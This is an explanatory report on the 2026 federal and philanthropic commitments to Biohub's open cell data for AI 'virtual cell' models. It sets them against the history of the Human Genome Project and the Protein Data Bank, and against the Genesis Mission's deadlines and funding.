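# US Department of Energy and NIH commitments to Biohub's AI biology data

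## Biohub, the two agencies and the idea of a virtual cell

On 7 October 2026 Biohub, a nonprofit research institute in California, announced that it and its partners had committed $1.8 billion to open data for training AI models of living cells. The partners include two US government agencies. The Department of Energy (DOE) pledged more than $500 million over five years for laboratory measurement, modeling and computation. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed to coordinate the contribution of existing datasets, repositories and knowledge bases, which were built with more than $500 million of earlier federal spending. The $1.8 billion total includes that earlier spending. These figures come from Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). The partners want researchers to use the data to build a "virtual cell",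 a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug, a disabled gene or some other change.

### Biohub and Meta

Biohub is a philanthropic venture of Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Dr. Priscilla Chan, according to *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, a Reuters story on KSL from the day of the announcement. Over the past decade Biohub has developed measurement technologies and led open data projects such as Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human cell types. In April 2026 it launched the Virtual Biology Initiative with $500 million of its own money to generate and standardize data for predictive models of cells. The October commitments expand that programme.

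Meta, which is separate from Biohub, is also funding the initiative. It is contributing a combined $300 million with Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs; Biohub gives one figure for the three. Zuckerberg is thus connected to the project both as a donor to the nonprofit that runs it and as the head of a company that funds it. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, told Reuters that commercial funders may work with the data they pay for before the public can, while the government-funded work carries no such restriction.

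### The Office of Science and NIH

The DOE money comes through the department's Office of Science, which mainly funds physics and chemistry. The office is the largest federal supporter of basic research in the physical sciences, according to its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Its grants and contracts support more than 22,000 researchers at over 300 institutions and 17 national laboratories. It also builds and runs user facilities, which are laboratories whose instruments outside researchers may apply to use.

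The Department of Energy (DOE) has a part in cell biology because of its facilities. An X-ray source that physicists use to study a battery material can also reveal the shape of a protein, and a supercomputer can simulate either. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, said the department would contribute its fastest computers, its X-ray beamlines, the Joint Genome Institute and the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory. DOE's Office of Science also has its own biology program, Biological and Environmental Research (BER).

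Congress gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion for fiscal year 2026, a 1.9% increase (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts*). The White House had asked for about $7.1 billion. If DOE spread its pledge evenly, it would spend a little over $100 million a year on the cell data, or somewhat more than 1% of the office's budget.

NIH, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, is the country's medical research agency. It has 27 institutes and centers, and it conducts research in its own laboratories and funds research elsewhere, from basic biology to trials in patients. Its program funding for fiscal 2026 was $47.493 billion, which was $458 million more than the year before and more than five times the Office of Science's, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NIH also keeps a large share of the world's public biomedical data through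 its National Library of Medicine and the National Center for Biotechnology Information.

Both budgets are for the year that ended on 30 September 2026. Congress has not settled the 2027 figures, and the agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as still under negotiation.

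### How scientists measure the state of a cell

Nearly every cell in a person's body carries the same genes, about 20,000 of which hold instructions for making proteins. A liver cell differs from a nerve cell because different genes are active in each. The cell copies an active gene into short-lived molecules called messenger RNA, then builds the protein from those copies. Counting the copies gives an estimate of how active the gene was at that moment.

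Single-cell RNA sequencing is the common way to measure gene activity in individual cells. A technician separates a piece of tissue into single cells and attaches a different chemical tag to each cell's RNA. A sequencing machine then reads the whole mixture, and software sorts the readings by tag. The result is a very large table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene, where each entry is the number of RNA copies the machine detected. Most entries are zero, partly because most genes are inactive in any one cell and partly because the method misses many of the copies present.

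RNA is only a rough guide to what a cell is doing. A cell can build anywhere from a few to thousands of proteins from one RNA copy, and those proteins can last from minutes to days before the cell breaks them down. So researchers also measure proteins directly, for example by weighing protein fragments in a mass spectrometer or adding dyed antibodies that stick to one particular protein.

Biologists need images to see the shape of a cell and the position of anything inside it, which neither kind of count gives. Biohub is funding cryo-electron tomography, in which a microscopist freezes a cell and photographs a thin slice of it from many angles with an electron beam, and a computer combines the pictures into a three-dimensional view with near-atomic detail. It is also funding light microscopy that can cover millions to billions of cells in living tissue. Biohub's list also includes spatial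 transcriptomics, which has features of both counts and images. It maps molecular activity inside intact tissue, so researchers know which cells were neighbors.

Single-cell sequencing kills the cell, because the technician has to break it open to get at its RNA. Researchers therefore cannot sequence a cell, give it a drug, and sequence the same cell again. Instead, they split a batch of similar cells in two, treat one half, and compare the groups.

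### Perturbations and predictions

The treatment in such an experiment is a perturbation, a deliberate change to a cell whose effect the researcher can measure. It may be a drug, a hormone or a lack of oxygen, or the researcher may switch off a gene with an editing tool such as CRISPR. Researchers use perturbations because a catalogue of undisturbed cells contains only correlations. If two genes are always active together, the first may control the second, the second may control the first, or a third may control both. Switching off the first gene and measuring the second gene's activity can show whether the first controls the second.

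In human liver cells, the tuberculosis antibiotic rifampicin binds to a receptor that increases the activity of a gene called *CYP3A4*. The gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down many medicines, including the hormones in contraceptive pills, so the pill can fail in women who take rifampicin. An experimenter who treats one dish of liver cells with the drug, leaves a second dish untreated, and sequences both might get averages like the ones below. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

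| Gene | What it is for | RNA copies per cell, untreated | RNA copies per cell, with rifampicin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CYP3A4* | Enzyme that breaks down drugs | 20 | 200 |
| *ALB* | Albumin, a blood protein | 500 | 490 |
| *ACTB* | Part of the cell's internal skeleton | 60 | 61 |

A virtual cell would predict the values in the last column without the experiment. Its inputs are descriptions of the cell (its type, its donor, its measured state before treatment) and the perturbation (which drug, how much, for how long). Its output is the cell's expected state afterwards, for all 20,000 genes instead of only three, and ideally for proteins and the cell's appearance as well.

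The same thing in symbols: let *x* be the list of RNA counts in a cell, *c* the kind of cell and its circumstances, and *p* the perturbation. The model estimates P(*x* | *c*, *p*), the probability of each possible list of counts given that cell and that perturbation. It has to be a probability, since two liver cells in one dish will not react identically. The predicted effect on a single gene *g* is a difference between two averages:

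effect on *g* = E[*x*<sub>*g*</sub> | *c*, *p*] − E[*x*<sub>*g*</sub> | *c*, no perturbation]

For *CYP3A4* in the table this comes to 200 − 20 = 180 extra copies per cell.

To train the model, programmers feed it the results of many real experiments and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions come close to the measurements. They need to test it on experiments they kept out of the training data, because reproducing a result it was trained on, such as rifampicin's effect on liver cells, shows only that the model has memorized it. The model becomes useful when it correctly predicts the effects of a new drug, or of a familiar drug in a type of cell where nobody has tried it.

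The second of these can easily go wrong. Rifampicin, for example, barely activates the mouse version of the receptor. A model trained only on mouse liver data could predict mouse cells perfectly but lead a pharmacologist to expect no change in *CYP3A4* in patients, which would be badly wrong. This is why both Biohub and NIH (2026) want measurements across many more cell types and conditions than anyone has yet studied. The number of possible combinations is also the reason to want a model. Testing a thousand drugs at three doses in a hundred cell types would take 300,000 separate experiments, even without testing any drugs together.

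Nicole Kleinstreuer, the NIH deputy director who speaks for the agency on the project, wants "universal cell models" that can predict how *any* cell responds to an intervention. The partners are therefore aiming for much more than good predictions for liver cells and a few hundred drugs. NIH is more modest about how researchers would use the models, saying they would help find drug targets and decide which ideas deserve testing in the laboratory and the clinic. Researchers would still need experiments, but should waste fewer of them. Rives, who runs the programme's science, told Reuters that he expects accurate predictive models within five years, which is best read as the programme's target.

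### What makes data AI-ready

Suppose two laboratories have both tested rifampicin on liver cells and posted their tables online. One lists genes by short names such as *CYP3A4*, the other by database numbers. One gives the dose by weight, the other by number of molecules. One labels its cells "hepatocyte" and the other "liver", which might include blood vessel and immune cells. One has posted raw counts, and the other has rescaled them without explaining how. A biologist could reconcile the two files in an afternoon by emailing both laboratories. Nobody can do that by hand for thousands of datasets, and a model trained on the unreconciled data will learn false patterns from some of it.

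AI-ready data already has consistent formats and labels, and each dataset comes with a record of its origin, so a model can train on it directly. The record protects against a common error. If a laboratory processed all its drug-treated cells on Monday and all its untreated cells on Tuesday, the two groups will differ for reasons unrelated to the drug, such as a fresh bottle of reagent, and a model would learn those differences as effects of the drug. If the dates and batches are on file, a programmer can detect the problem and sometimes correct for it.

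Biohub says its job is to build a layer of "shared standards, common identifiers, and a single point of access" that lets the partners' datasets work together. It will standardize datasets with NIH for model training. DOE already had a similar task under the Genesis Mission, the programme it leads to speed up science with AI. When President Trump created the mission, he gave the department 120 days to catalog suitable datasets and develop systems for tracking their provenance (the record of their origin), metadata (the labels that describe their contents) and standardization, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*.

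### "Super Intelligence" on federal pages

Biohub and NIH use different terms for the same thing in their October announcements, which were published on the same day. Biohub credits NIH programs with developing "AI-ready biomedical datasets". NIH's sentence is almost identical but has "SI-ready biomedical datasets", and NIH explains that SI stands for Super Intelligence.

The change goes back to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, eight days before the announcement. He told executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* points out that the instruction applies to new material. Existing statutes,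 regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them. Biohub is a private body, so the order does not bind it.

The order defines superintelligence by borrowing the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In ordinary technical usage, the word means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. A model that predicts RNA counts in a liver cell fits the order's definition even if it doesn't exceed human abilities.

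DOE has also switched from "AI" to "super intelligence" in its announcements. In July 2026 the department published *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), whose full headline included "AI-Driven Scientific Discovery". It announced its next batch of awards on 8 October in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), though Giella found "AI" in half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed on that page. When the Genesis Mission began in November 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described it as an effort to use "artificial intelligence (AI)". The federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now calls it the nation's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative.

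The two terms may not stay interchangeable. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition of SI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The new definition could cover more or fewer systems than the current one, but Wiley Rein notes that federal law's scope will not change unless Congress amends the statutes.

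## 1986 to 2024: How the Department of Energy and NIH built shared biological data

DOE and NIH have built shared biological data together before, most famously in the Human Genome Project (1990 to 2003). The 2026 partners refer to that history, and Biohub says the research institutes advising it have experience of international collaborations "from the Human Genome Project onwards".

### Why an energy department studies genes

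DOE's interest in biology began with the atomic bomb. After the Second World War, Congress told the department's predecessors to study how radiation and the chemical by-products of energy production damage genes, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and the HGP*. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, William and Liane Russell found that mice were more than ten times as sensitive to radiation-induced mutations as fruit flies. Exposure limits for people had been based on fly experiments, so they were far too high. For a while Oak Ridge had the largest biological research laboratory in the world, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*.

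In December 1984 DOE sponsored a meeting at Alta, Utah, on whether new DNA methods could detect extra mutations among survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. The scientists concluded that the methods could not do this at any feasible scale. A year later Charles DeLisi, the new head of DOE's health and environmental research office, was reading a draft congressional report that discussed the same methods when he thought of a dedicated sequencing project. It would read the order of all three billion letters in human DNA.

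DeLisi had institutional motives too. *The Human Genome Project* (Cook-Deegan, 1991) draws on memos and personal notes to show that DeLisi and his colleague David Smith wanted a new mission for the national laboratories. DeLisi and his superior also wanted DOE to have the same standing in biology as in high-energy physics. Smith predicted that critics would call the work technical drudgery. DeLisi answered that the only question was whether the grinding work should be "spread out over 30 years or compressed into 10".

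Scientists at a DOE workshop in Santa Fe backed the idea in March 1986. To get started, DeLisi moved $4.5 million from other parts of DOE's 1987 budget, a common practice that Congress permits within limits. DOE also agreed on a multiyear budget with the White House before its scientific advisers first discussed what the project should cost.

### How the agencies divided the Human Genome Project

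Many biologists opposed the genome project. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years, which might have been right if the technology had not improved. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, urged colleagues to protest against "a waste of national resources", and others feared that the project would take money from individual researchers' grants. NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, was reluctant to back the project while biologists were divided. He endorsed it in early 1987, after Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico had introduced a bill to put DOE in charge. Congress then funded genome work at both agencies for fiscal 1988.

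On 1 October 1988, the Department of Energy and NIH signed an agreement to coordinate their work on the human genome, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline*. A joint subcommittee of the two agencies' advisers met regularly to plan the work, according to Human Genome News' *1988 Memorandum Sets Foundation for Interagency Cooperation* (1990). The Human Genome Project formally began on 1 October 1990.

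The Department of Energy's *History of the DOE Human Genome Program* (1992) describes how DOE and NIH divided the early work. DOE concentrated on instruments, software and physical maps, which put overlapping fragments of DNA in order along a chromosome. NIH was responsible for genetic maps, which researchers work out from the way DNA markers pass through families. It also funded physical mapping and studies of other organisms, such as mice. DOE's laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore already had machines that could sort human chromosomes, so the work could be split into 24 smaller jobs, one for each kind of chromosome. Los Alamos had also developed GenBank, the public DNA database that NIH took over in 1992.

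As the project moved from mapping to sequencing, DOE combined its genome centers at Livermore, Berkeley and Los Alamos into the Joint Genome Institute, which began operating in January 1997. Two years later the institute moved into shared premises in Walnut Creek, California. It sequenced chromosomes 5, 16 and 19 and was one of the five centers worldwide that produced the most sequence.

NIH paid for most of the American share of the Human Genome Project. The annual figures in the Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to about $1.0 billion from DOE and $2.8 billion from NIH for fiscal years 1988 to 2003, excluding construction. Human sequencing took only a small fraction of the budget because the agencies also paid for new technology, studies of other organisms and research on ethics. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome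 Project* (2003), the consortium finished in April 2003, more than two years early, at an official cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with a forecast of about $3 billion.

DOE's annual spending on the genome peaked at about $90 million in 2002. Its 2026 pledge for cell data averages over $100 million a year, though a dollar bought considerably more in 2002.

### The Bermuda rules

From 1992 the two agencies required genome researchers to deposit their data in public databases within six months, which left time to check for errors and apply for patents. In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda, where John Sulston of Britain's Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis proposed releasing data much faster. The two men had already been sharing the DNA sequence of a nematode worm every day. Under the rules they drafted, large centers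 would automatically post any assembled human DNA sequence longer than 1,000 letters on their websites, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to the public databases at once.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the proposal mainly to practical needs. Laboratories that saw one another's results each day could avoid sequencing the same region twice and catch mistakes early. Supporters also wanted to stop companies from patenting gene fragments of unknown function, and publishing the sequence makes such patents harder to get. They also wanted to prevent the big centers from exploiting data before everyone else had it.

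Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, favored open data but hated the rules. He thought researchers needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a sequencing machine was running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a nonprofit sequencing laboratory in Maryland, didn't mind if centers chose nightly release, but they objected to making every laboratory release data nightly, before anyone had reviewed it.

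Centers did not always meet the goal of daily release, and some were still releasing data only once a quarter in 1997. Aristides Patrinos, the head of biology at DOE, was skeptical of daily release, but the department adopted it by 1998 without issuing a formal policy. Patrinos later recalled that NIH, which controlled most of the money, could easily have ignored a protest from DOE.

The sharpest dispute was with Germany. Its research ministry let German scientists keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of drug companies three months of privileged access. The companies paid for a patenting and licensing agency but for none of the sequencing. In March 1997 Patrinos and Francis Collins, who led the genome project at NIH, warned the ministry that a program with such restrictions was not really part of the Human Genome Project. Germany dropped the restrictions for its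 sequencing centers within a year. The ministry later said it could not trace any patent to the early access. In 2026 DOE and NIH joined an initiative that also gives commercial funders early access to data, though those funders are paying for the data they get early.

### Celera's competing genome

In May 1998 Venter announced that a new company, soon called Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome sooner and far more cheaply than the public project. Celera would read fragments from the whole genome at once, without mapping it first, and use a computer to fit them together by their overlaps. The company planned to release data every three months, sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of genes. DOE considered working with Celera that year, but the idea collapsed when the leaders of the Wellcome Trust found out. The Trust, a British charity, was the public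 project's other main funder.

In June, a House committee held a hearing on whether a publicly funded genome project was still needed. Collins argued that nothing bound Celera to its promise to release data quarterly, since its stockholders might decide to stop giving data away. He also said that only the public project had committed to closing every gap in the sequence. Although Olson disliked daily release, he shared the concern about gaps. Venter replied that Celera would study a small set of important genes thoroughly instead of patenting fragments in bulk. He had earlier suggested that the public project could sequence the mouse genome.

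The public project concentrated its work in five centers, adopted the same new sequencing machines as Celera and announced a draft in June 2000. Celera used the public data as it appeared. *Notes from a Revolution* credits the competition with producing a better genome sooner than either side could have managed alone. Maxson Jones and colleagues add that the contrast between the two sides on patents was exaggerated, because public laboratories were patenting genes too.

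The public sequence went into GenBank with no restrictions on its use. Celera let academics download up to a million letters a week for free and charged companies for access. At its peak, about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions subscribed, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*. The business brought in hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Agres's *Dueling Databases*, but subscribers did not renew. In 2005 Celera closed the service and gave GenBank 30 billion letters of human, rat and mouse DNA.

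The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that the public project had sequenced first with genes whose sequences Celera had restricted for a time. The public genes had 20–30% more scientific citations and a similar advantage in the development of diagnostic tests, according to Maxson Jones and colleagues. This is better evidence for open data than the speeches of 1998, because it measures what researchers and companies later did.

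### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank is a closer precedent for training an AI model than the Human Genome Project, the usual precedent for big public biology. The bank is an open archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It started in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York with seven structures, which staff sent out by mail. The National Science Foundation began funding it in 1975, according to the agency's *Protein Data Bank*, and DOE and NIH joined as direct funders in 1989. By the end of 1990, researchers had deposited 951 structures. A consortium based at Rutgers University won the contract to run the archive in 1998.

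In its early years, the archive withheld some data for up to four years after publication so that the scientists who had done the work could continue interpreting it before others could.

In November 2020 DeepMind announced that AlphaFold, its program for predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, could often match laboratory measurements. The company said it had trained the program on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank and on large databases of protein sequences. Two DeepMind scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

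A 2017 Rutgers analysis estimated that recreating the Protein Data Bank would cost $12 billion, according to RCSB PDB, the consortium that runs it. A later grant summary on Grantome put the cost at nearly $14 billion for more than 137,000 structures, or about $100,000 each. Both estimates come from people connected with the archive, and both measure the cost of repeating the experiments. Running the archive costs far less. Its latest federal funding, which lasts through 2028, totals $49.4 million, according to Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*.

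Over five decades, thousands of researchers worked out structures for their own purposes, not to produce training data, and the archive collected the results. The work cost $14 billion. The $1.8 billion for cell data is roughly an eighth of that sum, and the partners hope to have useful models within a few years.

### How far the comparison with cells holds

An entry in the Protein Data Bank consists mainly of a list of atoms with three coordinates for each. Researchers check a prediction by laying the predicted atoms over the measured ones and seeing how far apart they are. Since 1994, the organizers of a contest called CASP have run blind tests of this kind, using proteins whose structures are not yet public. AlphaFold's median score in the 2020 contest was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results.

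The genome project's target was "finished" sequence, meaning fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and no gaps except where existing technology could not read the DNA reliably. In 2003 the consortium reported that it had covered 99% of the gene-containing regions and had fewer than 400 gaps left.

The format of cell data is only partly standardized. Many laboratories store RNA counts in a common file format called AnnData, but it does not standardize their labels and was not designed to hold microscope images. Biohub has not yet built the shared standards that would connect different kinds of measurement.

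Choosing how to measure success is a harder problem. In the invented rifampicin experiment from the previous section, a useless model that always predicts no change would be within about 2% of the right answer for *ALB* and *ACTB*. It would miss only *CYP3A4*, the one gene the pharmacologist cares about, predicting 20 RNA copies instead of 200. Most drugs barely affect most of a cell's 20,000 genes, so the same model could earn an excellent average score across all of them. Scoring only the genes that change would expose the model's failure, but researchers would have to decide how large a change counts. They also have to agree on whether the test should use new drugs, new cell types or new donors.

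Repeat measurements are also less consistent for cells than for proteins. Two laboratories that study the same protein under similar conditions usually get nearly the same structure, while two batches of liver cells can give different counts. Cell measurement also has no clear endpoint, unlike genome sequencing, which is complete at about the three-billionth letter. The precedents therefore make a strong case for sharing cell data openly, but give much weaker grounds for expecting a cell equivalent of AlphaFold to follow on schedule.

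### Cancer research on DOE supercomputers

On 27 June 2016, DOE and NIH's National Cancer Institute signed a five-year agreement called the Joint Design of Advanced Computing Solutions for Cancer. It was the two agencies' closest earlier attempt to build predictive models together. Four DOE laboratories took part, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory: Oak Ridge, Argonne, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore.

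One team worked on predicting how cancers respond to drugs in preclinical tests, which is close to what a virtual cell is supposed to do. Another simulated RAS, a family of proteins involved in many cancers, on the cell's membrane. A third analyzed population-wide data on cancer patients. The partners also developed CANDLE, software for running deep learning on supercomputers.

On DOE's website, Peterson described two of the early results. A language tool that ran on DOE's Summit supercomputer could find relevant information in millions of pages of text, and a method that ran on its Sierra machine combined AI with simulations of moving molecules. The work later continued on Frontier, DOE's first exascale computer, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. DOE mainly contributed computing, and the work mainly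 produced software and methods. For the 2026 project, DOE has also promised to make new measurements of cells.

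## November 2025 to July 2026: The Genesis Mission and NIH's part in it

The October 2026 commitments to cell data grew out of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order less than a year earlier. An executive order is a written instruction from the president that can change what federal agencies work on, but only Congress can give them money to spend. Officials announced several large sums during the mission's first year, but some were not new money, or not money at all.

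### What Trump ordered

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. Its text, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The mission aims to use the government's scientific datasets to train AI models and build AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps. The agents would test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

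The energy secretary, Chris Wright, is responsible for the mission inside DOE, and Darío Gil directs it. Trump gave "general leadership" to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who also coordinates the other agencies. DOE did most of the early work. By July 2026 the White House was describing Genesis as a government-wide effort that had begun at DOE and that the White House led.

DOE's main task under the order is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system with six parts. The table lists each part with an example of how it might be used for a virtual cell. The examples do not come from the order.

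| Part of the Platform | Possible use for a virtual cell |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers and secure cloud computing | Train the model on measurements from millions of cells |
| AI frameworks, including agents | Choose which drug or gene to test next |
| Simulation and design software | Simulate how a drug binds to a receptor |
| Foundation models for each scientific field | Provide a general cell model that researchers can adapt |
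| Secure access to datasets | Supply measurements of treated and untreated cells |
| Tools for automated experiments and manufacturing | Treat cells and measure them with robots |

A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The datasets may be public, federal, proprietary or synthetic. Synthetic data here means data that DOE's computers generated in simulations.

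The parts are meant to work together. If a cell model's predictions for rifampicin in kidney cells were very uncertain, an agent could choose to test the drug in those cells, a robotic laboratory could run the experiment, and programmers could add the result to the training data. An autonomous laboratory is one where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. It would be most useful for a problem like the virtual cell, where there are far too many possible experiments to run them all.

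### Which deadlines DOE met

Trump set DOE a series of deadlines, which fall on these dates when counted from the signing.

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 national challenges |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 24 March (120 days) | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other sources |
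| 22 July (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November (one year) | Report to the president, and again every year |

DOE does not have to publish any of this work, so outsiders can check only some of it. It announced its list of 26 challenges, more than the minimum, on 12 February. That was 20 days after the first deadline, though DOE may have sent Kratsios the list on time. Kratsios then had 30 days to review the list and coordinate a longer one with other agencies. The White House announced the longer list on 22 July, which was four or five months late if Trump meant Kratsios to finish it within the 30 days.

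The evidence on the 90-day and 120-day tasks is thin. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides that DOE officials showed three days after the 120-day deadline, described "efforts" on infrastructure, data, models and partnerships. The department's website describes teams at the national laboratories for the data, the infrastructure and the models. DOE was clearly doing the work, but neither source shows that it had a finished inventory. The 240-day deadline fell on the day of the Genesis summit in July, when the White House announced a challenge to build autonomous laboratories. That challenge is a plan for new laboratories rather than a review of existing ones.

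The 270-day deadline is the one DOE can best claim to have met. On 24 June the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a test flight vehicle called Aires Tide. NNSA engineers had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to move quickly from design to flight. NNSA (2026) called it "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". At the July summit DOE also demonstrated the Platform's entry point, a single login where people from partner institutions can sign in with their institutional accounts. According to CDO Magazine, it would give users access to commercial AI models, simulation agents and national laboratory datasets.

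Since DOE only had to "seek to demonstrate" a first version, it can reasonably say that it met the deadline two months early, though a first version is not a finished system. Johney Green, the director of Savannah River National Laboratory, told FedScoop in July that the laboratory was excited about using the Platform "as it emerges". That description fits the July evidence better than the one in DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform*, which calls it "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built".

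### The first $320 million

Congress had not appropriated any money for the Genesis Mission when Trump created it, and the order makes nearly every task subject to available appropriations. But DOE announced more than $320 million in awards on 10 December 2025, 16 days after the signing, which is too little time for an agency to run a grant competition. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) found that the awards seemed to mix new initiatives with programs DOE had already planned, and that DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024.

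Part of the $320 million came from the budget law that Trump signed in July 2025, so Congress had approved at least some of this research money before the Genesis Mission existed. The law gave DOE $150 million to work towards self-improving AI models for science, mainly by cleaning and preparing data, and gave the nuclear security agency another $115 million for AI.

The awards funded early work on the Platform. Four national laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will store AI models and scientific data and distribute them to researchers. Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million for a consortium that will build the self-improving models. DOE also supported 14 projects on robotics and automated laboratories and 37 on preparing data and developing models, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*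 (2025).

### The consortium and the 26 challenges

On 9 February 2026 DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium, a membership body for companies, universities, laboratories and charities. It helps members find partners and apply for funding, and gives them a single point of contact. Its working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. TechWerx, operated by the research organization RTI International, runs the consortium for DOE, according to DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). By July the members included all 17 DOE national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies.

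The 26 National Science and Technology Challenges followed three days later. Despite the national name, DOE wrote this first list around its own work, and nine of the 26 titles include "nuclear." IFP, a think tank, observed that the list extends beyond research to using AI in permitting and other administrative work at DOE. It also concluded that off-the-shelf language models would not be enough and that many of the challenges would need custom-built models.

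Only one challenge, "Scaling the Biotechnology Revolution", was mainly about biology. Its goal was to design organisms and biological processes to order, chiefly to make fuels, chemicals and other products. AI models would combine data on genes, molecules and images to work out how an organism's genes produce its traits, then guide automated experiments. A virtual cell would need much the same methods, but the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* mentions health in that challenge only in a list of areas that might benefit.

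Some of the February challenges have numerical targets. DOE wants power-grid planners to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster (*Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026). It also wants to build nuclear plants at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. In the biotechnology challenge, DOE promises to speed up industrial production "by orders of magnitude" but gives no starting figure.

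### From 5,000 applications to 297 projects

DOE opened its main competition on 17 March with $293 million. Teams could apply for either of two kinds of grant, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). Phase I grants pay $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, and Phase II grants pay $6 million to $15 million over three years. A team that does well in Phase I can compete for a Phase II grant in a later round.

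DOE received more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). On 22 July it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. BER, DOE's biology program, selected 58 of the 278. Selection does not guarantee a grant, because DOE still has to negotiate terms with each team and can withdraw.

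The largest project is a $60 million effort to build nuclear reactors faster and reduce their running costs. It is a Phase II award, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), but is four times the maximum DOE had announced in March. DOE did not give the total funding for the 278 projects.

On 8 October, the day after Biohub's announcement, DOE added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I projects. DOE officials put the first year's total at 297 projects, although the earlier 278 and these 18 add up to 296.

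The published figures allow a rough minimum for the cost. Leaving out the $60 million reactor project and the 12 awards from October, 283 projects remain. If each gets at least the smallest Phase I grant, the total in millions of dollars is:

60 + 159 + (283 × 0.5) ≈ 360

That is already more than the $293 million in the March call, so DOE has either found more money or will pay some teams less than the advertised minimum. But it is far below the $5 billion that Skinner reported the 278 projects would share. That would average $18 million per project, which is more than the advertised maximum. Skinner seems to have combined DOE's awards with a separate government-wide figure that the White House announced the same day.

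### The July summit

Kratsios presented the separate figure of "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies at the Genesis Mission Summit on 22 July. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the agencies would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The announcement does not break the total down by agency or type, so it is unclear how much is cash.

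Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). That suggests agencies were directing parts of their own budgets to Genesis rather than drawing on a new fund. NASA said it was still "exploring" how its missions, data and expertise could help.

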